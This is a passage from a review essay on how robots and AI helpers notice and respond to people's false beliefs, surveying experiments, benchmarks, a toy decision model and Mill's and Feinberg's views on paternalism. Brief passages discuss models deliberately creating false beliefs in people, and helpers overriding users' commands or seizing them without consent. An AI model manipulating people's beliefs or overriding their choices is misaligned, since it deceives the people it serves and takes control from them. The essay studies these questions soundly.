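| | Chance of a swap, before Pepper speaks | Pepper would report a swap if there was one | Pepper would report a swap if there wasn't | Chance of a swap, after Pepper speaks |
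|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 2% | 95% | 5% | 28% |
| Tom | 20% | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| Maya, if she suspects a trick | 20% | 95% | 5% | 83% |

The experiment would count Maya's and Tom's rejections of the correction the same way, but only Tom distrusts the robot. Maya would accept the correction if she had any reason to think someone had moved the balls, so an explanation might be enough for her. For a future study, Hellou and colleagues propose having Pepper explain that it saw the experimenter swap the balls during the questionnaire. They also suggest first showing participants a video of Pepper passing or failing a false-belief test, which would be more likely to affect Tom.

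Two changes to the design would separate these explanations. A person could deliver the correction to half the participants, in the same words as Pepper. Half of each group could also read a note saying where the balls were, instead of watching them go in. If people distrust robots, more of them should reject the correction from Pepper than from the person, whether they watched the balls or read the note. If they are relying on what they saw, fewer of those who only read the note should reject the correction, whether it comes from Pepper or the person. Letting Pepper open the box would not separate the explanations, because it would convince both Maya and Tom without either of them having to trust the robot.

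In *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers*, Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021) made the first of these comparisons in a different task. Their 75 participants estimated the lengths of lines on a screen, saw a partner's estimate and could then move their answer towards it. A third of them thought the partner was a person, a third a humanoid robot they had met beforehand, and a third a computer. The same algorithm produced the partner's estimates in all three groups, and its error was about half the participants'.

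Participants moved 23% of the way towards the supposed person's answers, 26% towards the computer's and 35% towards the robot's. The robot had significantly more influence than the other two, and the difference was largest at the start. Participants still gave every partner's answers less weight than their own, although the partner was better at the task, and on average they rated themselves as more accurate.

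On this evidence, people might have rejected a human stranger's correction about the balls just as often. But the comparison isn't exact. People can move a third of the way towards someone else's estimate of a length, but they can't compromise like that on which box a ball is in. The experimenter also wasn't a stranger, having set up the task and put the balls in the boxes. Participants may have trusted the experimenter over Pepper partly because of what they had seen the experimenter do.

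### When people side with the machine

People are much more willing to accept a robot's version of events when they haven't witnessed anything themselves. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video of a healthcare robot telling its user to take medication at 4 PM, when the user remembered the time as 5 PM. When asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered one. The memory belonged to a fictional character, so the viewers had no direct evidence of their own, such as having seen a ball go into a box.

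Viewers' choices varied with whom they blamed for the discrepancy. Of the 63 who thought the user had made a mistake, 55 followed the robot. So did 16 of the 35 who blamed the robot, and 12 of the 35 who thought someone else had changed its information. The researchers interpret the last two figures as signs of overtrust. However, they asked viewers to explain the discrepancy after the decision, so some may have chosen first and found a reason later.

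In half the videos, the robot responded to the user's doubts with details from its records, including that a change had come through a shared family account. Viewers of these videos were less likely to blame the user (22%, against 50% without the details) and more likely to suspect that someone else had changed the schedule (35%, against 5%). Excluding the few viewers who chose neither time, 52 of 83 followed the robot when it gave details and 61 of 83 when it didn't, which is not a significant difference. So an explanation won't always make a correction more convincing. Pepper's explanation of the swap would give Maya a reason to think that her belief was out of date, whereas the mention of a shared account gave viewers a reason to think that the robot's record was wrong.

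Medical questions may also encourage people to defer. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, participants readily gave up their own diagnosis when the AI offered another. Those who switched were about as confident in the new one as they had been in their own. Most people have little evidence of their own about a diagnosis, unlike people who have just watched someone put a ball in a box.

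Having their own evidence doesn't always protect people from a robot's mistake, though. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) had 22 secondary school students solve a geometry problem with a robot. The last part depended on a theorem the students had recently studied, and all of them produced evidence for the right answer, that one angle was twice another. The robot said it was four times as large. Three students gave in at once. The robot then gave the others up to six arguments, for example that the angle looked four times as large, after which 11 more gave in and eight still disagreed.

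So 14 of 22 people accepted a false correction, against 8 of 50 who accepted a true one. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the students were teenagers from a single class, an experimenter in the room secretly chose the robot's lines, and the robot kept arguing while Pepper did not. Some students may have agreed just to end the argument. But the result is still a problem for the advice to make robots more persuasive, since a persuasive manner works for false claims as well as true ones. Opening the box avoids this problem because it convinces people only if the ball is there.

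### A robot that mentions the swap when it gets there

*Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, describes a simulated robot whose correction comes closer to evidence. The robot tidies away a ball and a teddy bear. A person sees where the toys are and tells the robot which one to fetch first. Fog then covers the room and the toys change places. The robot goes where the person sent it, finds the wrong toy and says so.

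The robot uses a version of the model that explained the student's walk past the food trucks. In that model, the person moves and an onlooker infers what they believe. Here the robot moves and the person watches, so the robot has to estimate how its own actions change the person's belief about where the toys are:

new belief in w ∝ P(what the person sees | w, robot's position and action, earlier belief) × P(w and position | previous state, action) × earlier belief

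Here w is one possible arrangement of the toys. The program combines this update with plans it has learned for each order of collecting the toys to infer what the person believes and which toy they want first. It learns these plans by splitting the job into fetching and delivering each toy, and rewarding the robot for getting closer to the toy the person prefers.

This method lets the robot judge whether a correction has worked. In one test, a user wants the ball and sends the robot to the place where the teddy bear now is. The robot reports the swap. If the user then sends it to the other place, the program infers that they have accepted the correction. If the user instead tells it to pick up whatever is at the first place, the program infers that they still expect a ball, until they see the robot holding the bear. This second inference is less secure because the robot has to collect both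 toys anyway, so a user who believed the report might tell it to start with the bear.

The researchers then gave 110 people online one of four robots:

| The robot takes account of | What it does at the first toy |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and wishes | Says that someone has moved the toys, and asks whether to pick this one up or go to the other place |
| Beliefs only | Says that someone has swapped the toys, and picks this one up |
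| Wishes only | Says that it is picking up the object the person suggested |
| Neither | Goes to the place the person did not choose, and says that it is picking up the object |

Participants rated how well they understood what the robot was doing, how well they could predict it and how much it behaved as they expected. The researchers combined these ratings into a transparency score. Both robots that took account of beliefs scored significantly higher than either robot that didn't. The robot that also considered wishes did not score significantly higher than the one that considered only beliefs.

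Trust was highest for the robot that considered only beliefs, although the researchers had expected it to be highest for the most transparent robot. The only significant difference was between the robot that considered only beliefs and the one that considered neither. The least trusted robot had asked people what they wanted and then ignored the answer, while the Pepper that didn't correct people in the experiment with the balls did what they told it. This may explain why trust differed here but not in that experiment.

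Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that their robot reduces false beliefs, but their study shows only that people notice and appreciate being told about changes in the room, not that they believe what they are told. Participants rated the robot higher than two others for helping them understand the changes, but those two never mentioned the changes. The questionnaire also had no question about where participants now thought the toys were.

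### When the user corrects the robot

In all these experiments, the researchers knew who was wrong. A robot in someone's home lacks that information, and its camera data is sometimes wrong. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes treating neither the person nor the robot as the expert. Both update their views through dialogue, which starts when the person interrupts or does something the robot didn't expect.

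*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* turns a similar idea into a working system, using a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model identifies the action and the object, then searches the robot's records for the point where they conflict with the assumption behind the question. The robot therefore doesn't need a complete model of the user's beliefs.

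| The user asks why the robot can't | What the search finds | Can the user put it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the pineapple | The robot has no such object in its database | No, this takes an expert |
| Grasp the purple mug | It knows mugs, but has not located this one | Yes |
| Cut the apple | Nobody has trained it to cut | No, this takes an expert |
| Pour into the green mug | It has no record that it is holding the bottle | Yes |
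| Grasp the apple | It can | Yes, if it has overlooked the apple the user means |

The robot explains what it found. A user who was mistaken can accept the explanation, correct their belief and carry on. If the robot was mistaken, the user can object, for example by saying "But the drawer is actually closed!", and the system then changes the robot's record to match what the user said.

For a missing object, the language model, which can also interpret images, first looks for it in the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the system adds the object anyway and asks the user to steer the gripper towards it to record its position. This step is a useful check because a user who is wrong about the mug will have nothing to steer towards. The system has no such check when the user says the drawer is closed or the microwave is open.

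The researchers ran two sequences on the real robot, and it answered every question correctly. They also ran 40 written test conversations three times each on a simulated copy. The system was right every time about objects the robot had failed to locate. It correctly explained 78.8% of the actions blocked by an unmet condition, and 78.1% of its suggestions for finding an object were right. Many errors in the second group came from odd labels. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes misread as a bag. Adding a short dictionary of such terms raised the figure to 92.4%. A model given the same pictures but not the robot's records did considerably worse on all three tests.

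No users took part in the tests, so they don't show whether people would accept the robot's explanations or how often they would object when the robot was right. If a user objects, the robot accepts the user's version. This works well when the user can see the drawer, but if the user is mistaken, the robot replaces a true belief with a false one.

### Checking before believing anyone

A robot can also treat a person's correction as a claim that may be false. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, give it four options: accept the claim, reject it, ask the person about it, or go and look. If π is the probability that the claim is true, the expected losses from the first two are

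accept: (1 − π) × cost of believing a false claim

reject: π × cost of dismissing a true one

Looking requires a trip but shows whether the claim is true, so the robot looks when the loss from the trip is smaller than the expected loss of every other option. In one example, a simulated user says that a saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The robot has no idea whether this is true, and either mistake would mean a loss of 1, so accepting and rejecting the claim each have an expected loss of 0.5. The loss is 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for looking, so the robot opens the cabinet, finds only a bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

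General knowledge can make the trip unnecessary. Cheng and colleagues counted where objects had been in earlier training games and used the counts to estimate π. Suppose saltshakers had been in the place the user names 18 times and never in the one alternative. The formula adds one to each count, which makes the claim 95% probable. The expected loss from accepting it is then 0.05, so the robot accepts the claim.

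In 340 simulated cases, half of them with false claims, this version of the robot made four factual errors. It took about half an action less per case than a version that treated every claim as equally likely to be true or false. In a second set of 308 cases, it again made four errors, while a robot that relied on the same counts without looking or asking made 32. A robot that could ask but not look did about as well overall, so it remains unclear whether looking is any better than asking.

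When the simulated robot opens a cabinet, the program gives it a complete and accurate list of the contents. But the wheelchair robot's users often object because its camera has missed something, and a second look from the same place may miss it again. Moving the wheelchair gives the robot a different view, which is better evidence about who is wrong.

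## Household assistants that must decide when to step in

A robot that watches a household all day will notice many false beliefs that do no harm. Someone who goes to bed thinking the milk is on the top shelf, when it is in the refrigerator door, doesn't need to know until breakfast. A robot that pointed out every such mistake would soon annoy the household. It has to decide whether and when to help before it chooses between telling a person where something is and fetching it.

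*MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test, left this decision out. It has 590 household scenes, created in two simulators. In 390 of them, someone has a false belief, typically about where an object is. In the other 200, someone has a goal they haven't stated. For example, a person puts a carrot on a cutting board and starts searching, presumably for a knife. A model watches the whole video, then writes what happened, what the people believe and want, and what a robot should do about it.

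The researchers call the first task "false-belief correction", but their model answers include both kinds of help. In one scene, Alice leaves an apple on the table and David puts it in the refrigerator. The right answer is to take it out and hand it to her, which gets her the apple without first correcting her belief. In some scenes, the camera doesn't show where the object went, so the right answer is to remind the person that it has moved. This corrects the false belief, but the person still doesn't know where to look.

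Nine trained people who did the task chose 26% of the actions in the reference answers. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose about 3%, and a small model that the researchers trained on other scenes from the set chose 15%. Even the people scored low, probably because the measure gives no credit for other sensible ways of helping.

The false-belief videos end with the person coming back to search, which always signals that it is time to help. The MindHelper Challenge, a 2026 follow-up, removes this signal. Its scenes play out in the simulators while the robot watches, and the robot can act at any point and see what its action changes. In some episodes, the right choice is to do nothing throughout.

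### The apple in the refrigerator

In MindHelper, a false belief justifies stepping in only if it blocks what the person is doing. The team's own method, MindClaw, applies this rule using a belief table and a component called the trigger. As in Pepper's program, the table records where things are and, separately, where each person thinks they are. After each observation, the trigger chooses whether to update the table, reason about whether someone needs help, generate an action or do nothing. It keeps choosing until it picks one of the last two.

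The next table follows the challenge's apple example and adds some details. David leaves an apple on the table, and Mia moves it while he is out.

| What the robot sees | Where the apple is | Where David thinks it is | What the trigger selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| David leaves the apple on the table and goes out | Table | Table | Update both entries, then nothing |
| Mia puts it in the refrigerator | Refrigerator | Table | Update the first entry, then nothing |
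| David comes back and reads | Refrigerator | Table | Nothing |
| David looks on the table, then walks around the room | Refrigerator | Table | Reason, then act |
| The robot hands him the apple | With David | With David | Update both entries, then nothing |

David is mistaken while he reads, but he doesn't want the apple, so the robot stays silent. By the time the robot acts, he has looked on the table and not found the apple, so he is ignorant rather than mistaken, like Alice after she searches Cabinet 1.

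The record of David's false belief is still useful because it explains why he went to the table, and so what he is probably looking for. His search is further evidence that he wants the apple, much as Omar's next move at the café door showed whether he wanted coffee. The robot gets this evidence by letting David make a wasted trip, which does little harm when all he wants is an apple.

The researchers ran the trigger on practice episodes and had a language model compare its successes with its failures and turn the differences into rules, such as when to add an entry for what someone believes. The trigger applies the clearest rules automatically and uses a language model for the remaining cases, with the other rules as guidance. Because the trigger calls for reasoning and action only when they are needed, MindClaw uses about half as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes)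 per episode as GPT-5.4 alone.

### How a robot that never helps can score 50%

The researchers measured how often each model stepped in at the right time when someone needed help, and how often it stayed silent when nobody needed it. They also watched recordings of the episodes to check whether the robot completed the task.

| Model | On time when needed | Silent when not needed | Average of the two | Completed the task |
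|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindClaw | 35.71% | 99.90% | 67.81% | 14.36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.59% | 99.51% | 55.05% | 3.80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00% | 86.61% | 43.31% | 2.25% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.05% | 94.27% | 53.16% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.00% | 99.96% | 49.98% | 0.00% |
| OneThinker | 0.00% | 100.00% | 50.00% | 0.00% |

The researchers also tested a smaller Qwen3-VL model, InternVL3.5-8B and two models built for reasoning about video, Video-R1 and VideoAuto-R1. None completed a task or stepped in on time in more than 12% of cases. The abstract gives MindClaw's on-time rate as 36.63%, but the results table gives 35.71%, and only the table's figure fits the reported average.

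OneThinker has a perfect score for silence because it stayed silent in every episode, including those where someone needed help. Its average is 50%, the same as any assistant that never steps in would get. GPT-5.4's average is only 5 points higher, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's is below 50%.

Small differences in the silence score can still matter a great deal if people rarely need help. Suppose they need it in 100 of 10,000 episodes. MindClaw would help on time in 36 of those 100 and interrupt needlessly in about 10 of the other 9,900. GPT-5.4 would help on time in 11 and interrupt needlessly in about 49, so most of its interventions would be unwelcome. These figures assume that the silence score counts episodes, as the researchers define it. But a score of 99.96% is possible only with more than 2,000 cases, so they may have counted separate moments instead. In that case, needless interruptions could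 affect a larger share of episodes.

Counting the moments when the trigger correctly does nothing also raises its accuracy. It chose the right operation 89.71% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 88.76% with the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Those figures fall to 64.14% and 60.54% when the moments that call for no action are excluded.

The researchers used GPT-5.5 only inside the trigger, so the newest models they tested as complete assistants were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Little can therefore be inferred from the scores about newer models. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) includes GPT-6 in a different test, in which systems watch videos and decide when to speak. That test measures timing in general and doesn't focus on false beliefs.

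Their main score, F1, combines the share of needed interventions that a system made with the share of its interventions that people needed. A system that never speaks gets zero. When the systems knew what kind of help to give, GPT-6 scored 32.44%, and ProAgent, the researchers' own system, scored 42.43%. GPT-6 also spoke needlessly about 150 times an hour, compared with about twice an hour for ProAgent. When the systems knew only their general role, GPT-6 fell to 25.66%. In that condition, another system, Dispider, made fewer needless remarks than ProAgent but scored just 1.09% because it stayed silent when people needed help.

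### Without the belief table

The MindHelper team also tested MindClaw with parts of it missing.

| Version | Average of on-time help and correct silence | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 67.81% | 14.36% |
| Without the learned rules | 65.26% | 3.06% |
| Without the belief table | 61.39% | 0.00% |

Without the belief table, the robot completed no tasks. The trigger did not fire in 76% of the cases that required an action. The researchers conclude that the robot needs an explicit record of each person's beliefs to recognize when to help.

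But the belief table also records where things are, so without it the robot may lose track of the apple itself as well as of what David believes about it. The averages suggest that this loss matters. Even if the robot stayed silent every time it should have, an average of 61.39% means it helped on time in at least 23% of the cases that needed it, about twice GPT-5.4's rate. So the robot still stepped in at the right moment fairly often, but then failed to do anything useful. Deleting only the entries for people's beliefs would show how much those entries contribute. A robot that remembered the apple's location and saw David searching might do quite well without them, like the teleological helper in the debate about infants.

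Without the learned rules, the trigger did nothing in 61% of the cases where it should have recorded what someone believed, so the robot lacked that information when it needed it later.

MindClaw's scores also come from simulators that supply both images and symbolic information about the scene. A robot in a real kitchen would have to work out from its cameras what is in the refrigerator and who saw it go in.

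### Knowing what someone believes and using it

Models may have scored low because they can state what people believe but can't act on it. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this gap with teams of agents in a simulated house. Each agent runs on a language model, can enter only certain rooms and can send only a few messages. One agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another can reach it. At the end, the researchers ask each agent what another one knows. They kept only tasks that agents could complete when they all had full information, so that poor navigation would not explain the failures.

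No model succeeded in all three attempts at any hard task. The models did much better at answering questions about each other's beliefs, and Juneja and colleagues conclude that the models can't reliably use what they can report about those beliefs. The pattern is less clear in the average across all seven models and both difficulty levels.

| Tasks | Completed the task | Answered correctly about beliefs |
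|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19% | 19% |
| Hard | 5% | 45% |

The gap between answering and acting does not appear on the standard tasks, where the two Gemini models were better at acting than at answering. The hard tasks came from a program that the researchers steered more strongly towards tasks current models fail to complete. They did not steer it towards difficult questions, so this selection may explain part of the gap. Three models also had missing attempts, which the researchers counted as failures.

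Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and traced 37 to how the agents handled who knew what. In seven cases, an agent had a fact its partner needed but passed it on only after the partner had acted on a wrong guess. In one of these, the agent named the right cabinet after its partners had put the object on the wrong one.

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) obtained a very different result by telling models which beliefs to create. For example, a model might have to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room. It can't talk to Liam, but it can move objects and send people in and out of rooms. It has to create true beliefs by making sure the person is there to see what happens, and false ones by changing things while the person is away.

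GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the 40 human participants. On tasks that involved false beliefs, it succeeded in 350 of 440 cases when it had to act, and in 338 of 440 when it only had to answer questions about a matching story. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in 160 cases when it had to act and 356 when it only had to answer questions.

So a strong model can plan around people's beliefs when its instructions state those beliefs and people go where it sends them. In EnactToM, the agents must work out who needs to know what, and in MindHelper, the robot must notice that someone needs help. Noticing these needs may be harder than planning around beliefs the model has been given, but the three tests differ in too many other ways to be sure.

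A helper with this skill could correct David without speaking, for example by leaving the refrigerator open as he walks past. It could also keep him mistaken. All the models, like the human participants, were better at creating true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues take as a good sign for safety. But the difference was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the weaker models, so it may not last as models improve.

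### Helping before the goal is certain

MindClaw's belief table lists a single location for each object and person, with no probabilities. The MindZero model, which the introduction mentioned for proposing several hypotheses, is more cautious. Zhang and colleagues train it by showing it what someone did and rewarding it for a good set of explanations:

reward = Σ q × log[P(actions | m) × P(m)] − Σ q × log q

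Here m is one hypothesis about what the person wants or believes, and q is the probability the model gives it. The first sum is larger when the model puts its probability on hypotheses that are plausible and make the actions likely. Alone, this sum would favor putting all the probability on the single best guess, so the second term rewards spreading it out. For a fixed set of hypotheses, the total is highest when the probabilities follow Bayes' rule. In Alice's case, this gives 86% to the hypothesis that she wants soup and has a false belief. The training data doesn't need labels for what people were thinking.

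MindZero tests a helper that watches someone do household chores and fetches what they seem to need. A small model, Qwen3-4B, sped people up by 2.3% before MindZero training and 19.1% after it. The gain was 10.3% with only one hypothesis at a time, and 5.2% without the term that spreads out the probabilities. In a simpler grid game, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did not help, because their guesses about the goal kept changing and the helper kept turning around.

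Twelve people then did four household tasks in the simulator. MindZero sped them up by 19.7% and Gemini 3 Flash by 23.4%, but the difference between the two was not significant. These experiments tested whether the helper could infer goals in time to be useful, not whether it could help someone with a false belief.

Bortoletto, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ProToM*, use probabilities to decide whether to speak. Their assistant watches two people with separate goals and can suggest that one do something for the other. It first calculates how many steps each message would save:

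benefit = Σ P(goals) × (steps without the message − steps with it)

Suppose telling Alice where the bowl is would save her five steps if she wants soup and waste one if she wants coffee. If the assistant is 90% sure she wants soup, the expected benefit is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 1 = 4.4 steps. If it is only 40% sure, the benefit is 1.4. The researchers set the threshold for speaking at 2 in their cooking game, so the assistant would speak in the first case and stay silent in the second. The message must also be likely to change what the person does, so the assistant doesn't tell Alice about Cabinet 2 when she is already on her way there.

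Eighteen people played the cooking game in pairs. The pairs completed all of their tasks with ProToM and 66% with GPT-4o, which slowed the players down. GPT-4o sent slightly more messages than ProToM, and players ignored twice as many of them. The researchers used GPT-4o, already an old model, because they needed fast answers. The more capable o3 took an average of 49 seconds for each step of the game.

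### When waiting is too late

MindHelper's rule works in the apple example because David loses only a few seconds. Suppose instead that he thinks a hot pan is cold. The false belief doesn't block him until he picks up the pan, and by then he has burned his hand.

Some people act on a false belief without meeting any obstacle. *MindPower* includes scenes in which a person leaves without turning off a tap. If they think they turned it off, they won't search for anything or look puzzled, so a robot that waits for signs of trouble will detect none until the water reaches the floor. Someone who wrongly thinks there are plenty of apples may also finish shopping without difficulty and discover the mistake at home.

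A better rule would compare the expected loss from waiting with the loss from interrupting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that interrupting David is a loss of 1 unit and that there is a 10% chance he will act on his false belief in the next minute. If acting on it means looking for the apple in the wrong place, a loss of 2 units, the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 and the robot should stay silent. If it means burning himself on the pan, a loss of 100 units, the expected loss is 10 and the robot should warn him now, although nine times out of ten he would not have touched the pan. ProToM's formula could make this comparison if it counted harm as well as steps.

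The robot has weaker evidence when it warns David early, because it has not yet seen what he will do. This matters less if the robot only speaks, since "The pan is hot" takes a second to hear and does no harm if he already knows. Taking the pan away would be much more intrusive if the robot had misread him. However, a warning doesn't help someone who doesn't believe the robot, and some errors happen too quickly for a warning.

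Robots can learn to act before trouble is visible. Yang and colleagues give the example of a pot about to boil over. Their annotators watch a whole video to see what happens, then go back and mark the earlier signs that should have prompted a response. During training, the model gets only the video up to each moment, so it has to learn to recognize those signs. *Assistance Without Interruption* (2026) labels the step in a person's activity at which the robot should help, for example by bringing a knife to the counter at a particular point in the cooking, and requires the robot to help without interrupting the person.

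MindHelper counts help as on time only if it falls within a set window. In the apple episode, the robot is supposed to wait until David is stuck. If the same scoring applied to the hot pan, a warning before he touched it would count as too early.

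## When acting around an error beats correcting it

A robot that sees David about to grab a hot pan can warn him that it is hot, or lift the pan off the stove itself. The warning helps only if he hears it in time and believes it. Lifting the pan works whatever he believes, but he may still think the handle is cool when he cooks alone tomorrow.

### Seven cases side by side

| Case | What the person was wrong about | How the helper knew | What the helper did | Did the person find out? |
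|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants and the caterpillar | Which box held the toy | Saw the toy move while the man was out | Mostly fetched the toy, sometimes told him | He would have on seeing the toy, but he was following a script |
| Lunar Lander | The game's physics, probably | Fitted a model to earlier play | Replaced the player's commands | No, and players felt they understood the physics better |
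| Food trucks | Which truck stood behind the building | Followed the student's path and line of sight | Nothing, since onlookers only judged his beliefs | Yes, by walking far enough to look |
| Jaco arm | How the arm responded to commands | Used a model of how other people had learned | Exaggerated the arm's bias for a while | Probably in part, but nobody tested them with the teaching off |
| Pepper in the kitchen | Where the bowl was | Kept track of who was in the room | Planned to tell Alice or move the bowl | Only if Pepper told her |
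| Pepper and the three balls | Which box held which ball | Kept track of the swap | Told the participant, then complied if they refused | Most did not believe it |
| David's apple | Where the apple was | Kept a table of beliefs and watched him search | Waited until he was stuck, then handed him the apple | Yes, by looking on the table |

Five of these mistakes are about where something is. The person usually discovers such a mistake eventually by looking, whatever the helper does, though Pepper can prevent this by putting the bowl back before Alice opens the cabinet. The Lunar Lander players were instead mistaken about the dynamics, and the better the assistant worked, the less reason they had to suspect that they were wrong.

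The infants also had much better evidence than the Lunar Lander assistant, because they had seen what the man missed and the assistant had only the players' commands.

None of the seven studies compared people who were given a correction with people who were given a workaround, so they don't show directly which serves people better. They do suggest what the answer depends on.

### A simple model of the choice

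The following model is an illustration, and all but one of its numbers are invented. It uses eight quantities:

- q is the chance that the helper's diagnosis is right, meaning that the person has the goal and the false belief that the helper attributes to them.
- L is the loss the person avoids on each occasion if the help works.
- H is the harm on each occasion if the helper is wrong.
- n is the number of occasions.
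- k is the cost of acting, which the helper pays every time.
- c is the cost of correcting, which the helper pays once.
- a is the chance that the person accepts a true correction.
- b is the chance that the person accepts a false one.

Compared with doing nothing, the two kinds of help are worth:

acting = n(qL − (1 − q)H − k)

correcting = n(qaL − (1 − q)bH) − c

The probabilities a and b appear only in the second formula because acting around an error doesn't require the person to believe anything. In the table, L and H are both 10, k and c are both 1, and b is 0.1.

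| Setting | q | a | n | Acting | Correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person doubts the helper | 0.95 | 0.16 | 1 | **8.0** | 0.47 |
| The person trusts the helper and will face the problem often | 0.95 | 0.9 | 20 | 160 | **169** |
| The helper is unsure of its diagnosis | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.0 | **4.0** |

The 0.16 comes from the experiment with the balls, in which 8 of 50 people accepted a true correction from Pepper. At that rate, a correction usually changes nothing, so the helper does much better by acting. Acting remains better with more occasions. Across 20 of them, it would be worth 160, and correcting only 28.4.

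In the second setting, the person will probably believe the helper. On each occasion, correcting still loses 0.95 units compared with acting, because one true correction in ten fails. But it avoids the 1-unit loss from acting, and saves another 0.45 because the person usually rejects a false correction. Correcting is therefore better by 0.5 units per occasion, so it makes up its one-off loss after two occasions and is ahead from the third.

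Correcting can easily lose this advantage. If the person accepted fewer than about 85% of true corrections, acting would remain better however many occasions there were. Acting would also be better if it took no effort, since it would then be worth 180. Software can replace a command with almost no effort, so by this calculation the Lunar Lander assistant would have no reason to correct anyone.

In the third setting, there is a 40% chance that the helper has misunderstood. If it has and it acts, the person suffers the full harm of the mistake. If it speaks instead, the person can check the correction against what they know, and will reject nine false corrections in ten. For a single occasion with these values of a and b, correcting is better than acting whenever q is below 0.9. At a q of 0.4, correcting is still worth 2, while acting is worth −3, so even leaving the person alone is better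 than acting.

This works only if people can tell true corrections from false ones. If they accepted 90% of both, correcting would be worth 0.8 in the third setting, slightly less than acting. In the geometry experiment, 14 of 22 students eventually accepted a false correction from a robot. With b at that level, correcting would be worth about 1.8, which is still more than acting, but by a much smaller margin.

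### What the formulas leave out

The model assumes that someone who gets no help repeats the same mistake on all 20 occasions. Alice wouldn't, because one look in Cabinet 1 would correct her. For mistakes like hers, n is close to 1 unless the helper keeps hiding them. The model also assigns no value to skill, although constant help can keep people from learning to manage without it.

Another simplification is that the helper must choose one kind of help and stick to it. A real helper could both hand Alice the bowl and tell her where it was. It could also act around her error the first time and correct her before the second, or ask her a question before deciding.

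The number n also counts only occasions when the helper is present. Suppose a man thinks his dose is two tablets when it is one, and a dispenser at home releases one at a time without correcting him. He is safe at home, but he may take two when he travels, or tell his sister, who has the same prescription, to take two. Correcting him would protect both of them, but the formula for correcting omits this benefit.

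### Mill's unsafe bridge

Sometimes the payoffs favour help that many people would resent. Suppose a man is walking towards a bridge that will collapse under him. If L is 1,000 and the other values stay as in the third setting, acting is worth 595 and correcting 538.6. Under the model, grabbing him is therefore better than warning him, even though there is a 40% chance that he knows about the bridge and has his own reasons, and nine in ten people who didn't know would heed a warning.

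In the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considers a person who is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, when there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means being able to do what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the water.

When there is no time to warn someone, a is zero in the model, because nobody can act on a warning that comes too late. But Mill's reason for using force would apply even if there were time, since the man still wouldn't want to fall in. A warning that works would protect him just as well as force and also leave him free to cross if he had a reason to, which is most likely why Mill allows force only when there is no time to warn him.

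Mill also requires the harm to be certain. If there is only a danger of harm, only the person can judge whether his motive for crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him but not stop him. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

The same chapter applies this reasoning to poisons. The law may require a warning label, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the contents are poisonous. But requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase would sometimes stop people with a legitimate use for the poison. A label corrects a false belief with little inconvenience to people who already know the truth. It would have been enough for Williams's man with the petrol if he had read it before drinking.

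Turning the man back blocks his mistake without quite acting around it, since he wanted to get to the other side and is still on this one. Rowing him across would serve his intended goal. But seizing him gives the rescuer time to explain, and the man can then decide whether to look for a boat.

### Stopping someone in order to ask

Mill's example leaves open what to do when the bridge is certainly unsafe but nobody knows whether the man is aware of it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg answered with what he called soft paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* illustrates it by supposing that the man speaks only Japanese, so bystanders can't tell him about the danger. A soft paternalist would hold him back by force, but only to find out whether he knows. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to end his life, the soft paternalist must let him go. A hard paternalist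 thinks it is sometimes right to stop him anyway.

Feinberg's criterion is whether the choice is voluntary. Arneson (2005), in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, explains that on this view, preventing people from harming themselves is always a good reason for a criminal law if their conduct is less than substantially voluntary. Feinberg was writing about what the law may forbid, but applying his idea to a robot in a kitchen seems a small further step, because a robot that grabs someone's arm also needs a justification.

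Soft paternalism improves on the model by adding the option of a temporary intervention. In the example with the 40% chance of a mistake, the helper can hold the man for ten seconds and question him, instead of dragging him away or just calling out to him. He then learns of any mistake in time, and loses only ten seconds if he isn't mistaken.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. A weak paternalist would restrain someone who jumps out of a window believing he will float to the ground, but not someone who jumps because he thinks spontaneity is important. Helpers that act on a person's intended goal are at most weak paternalists, since they accept the goal and interfere only with the means.

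Assistants that act around a person's error are often not paternalistic. On the encyclopedia's analysis, an act is paternalistic only if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without consent and solely for that person's good. Handing Alice a bowl interferes very little. The assistant that Reddy and colleagues built interferes more, since it can fire a different engine from the one the player chose.

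### Help that nobody mentions

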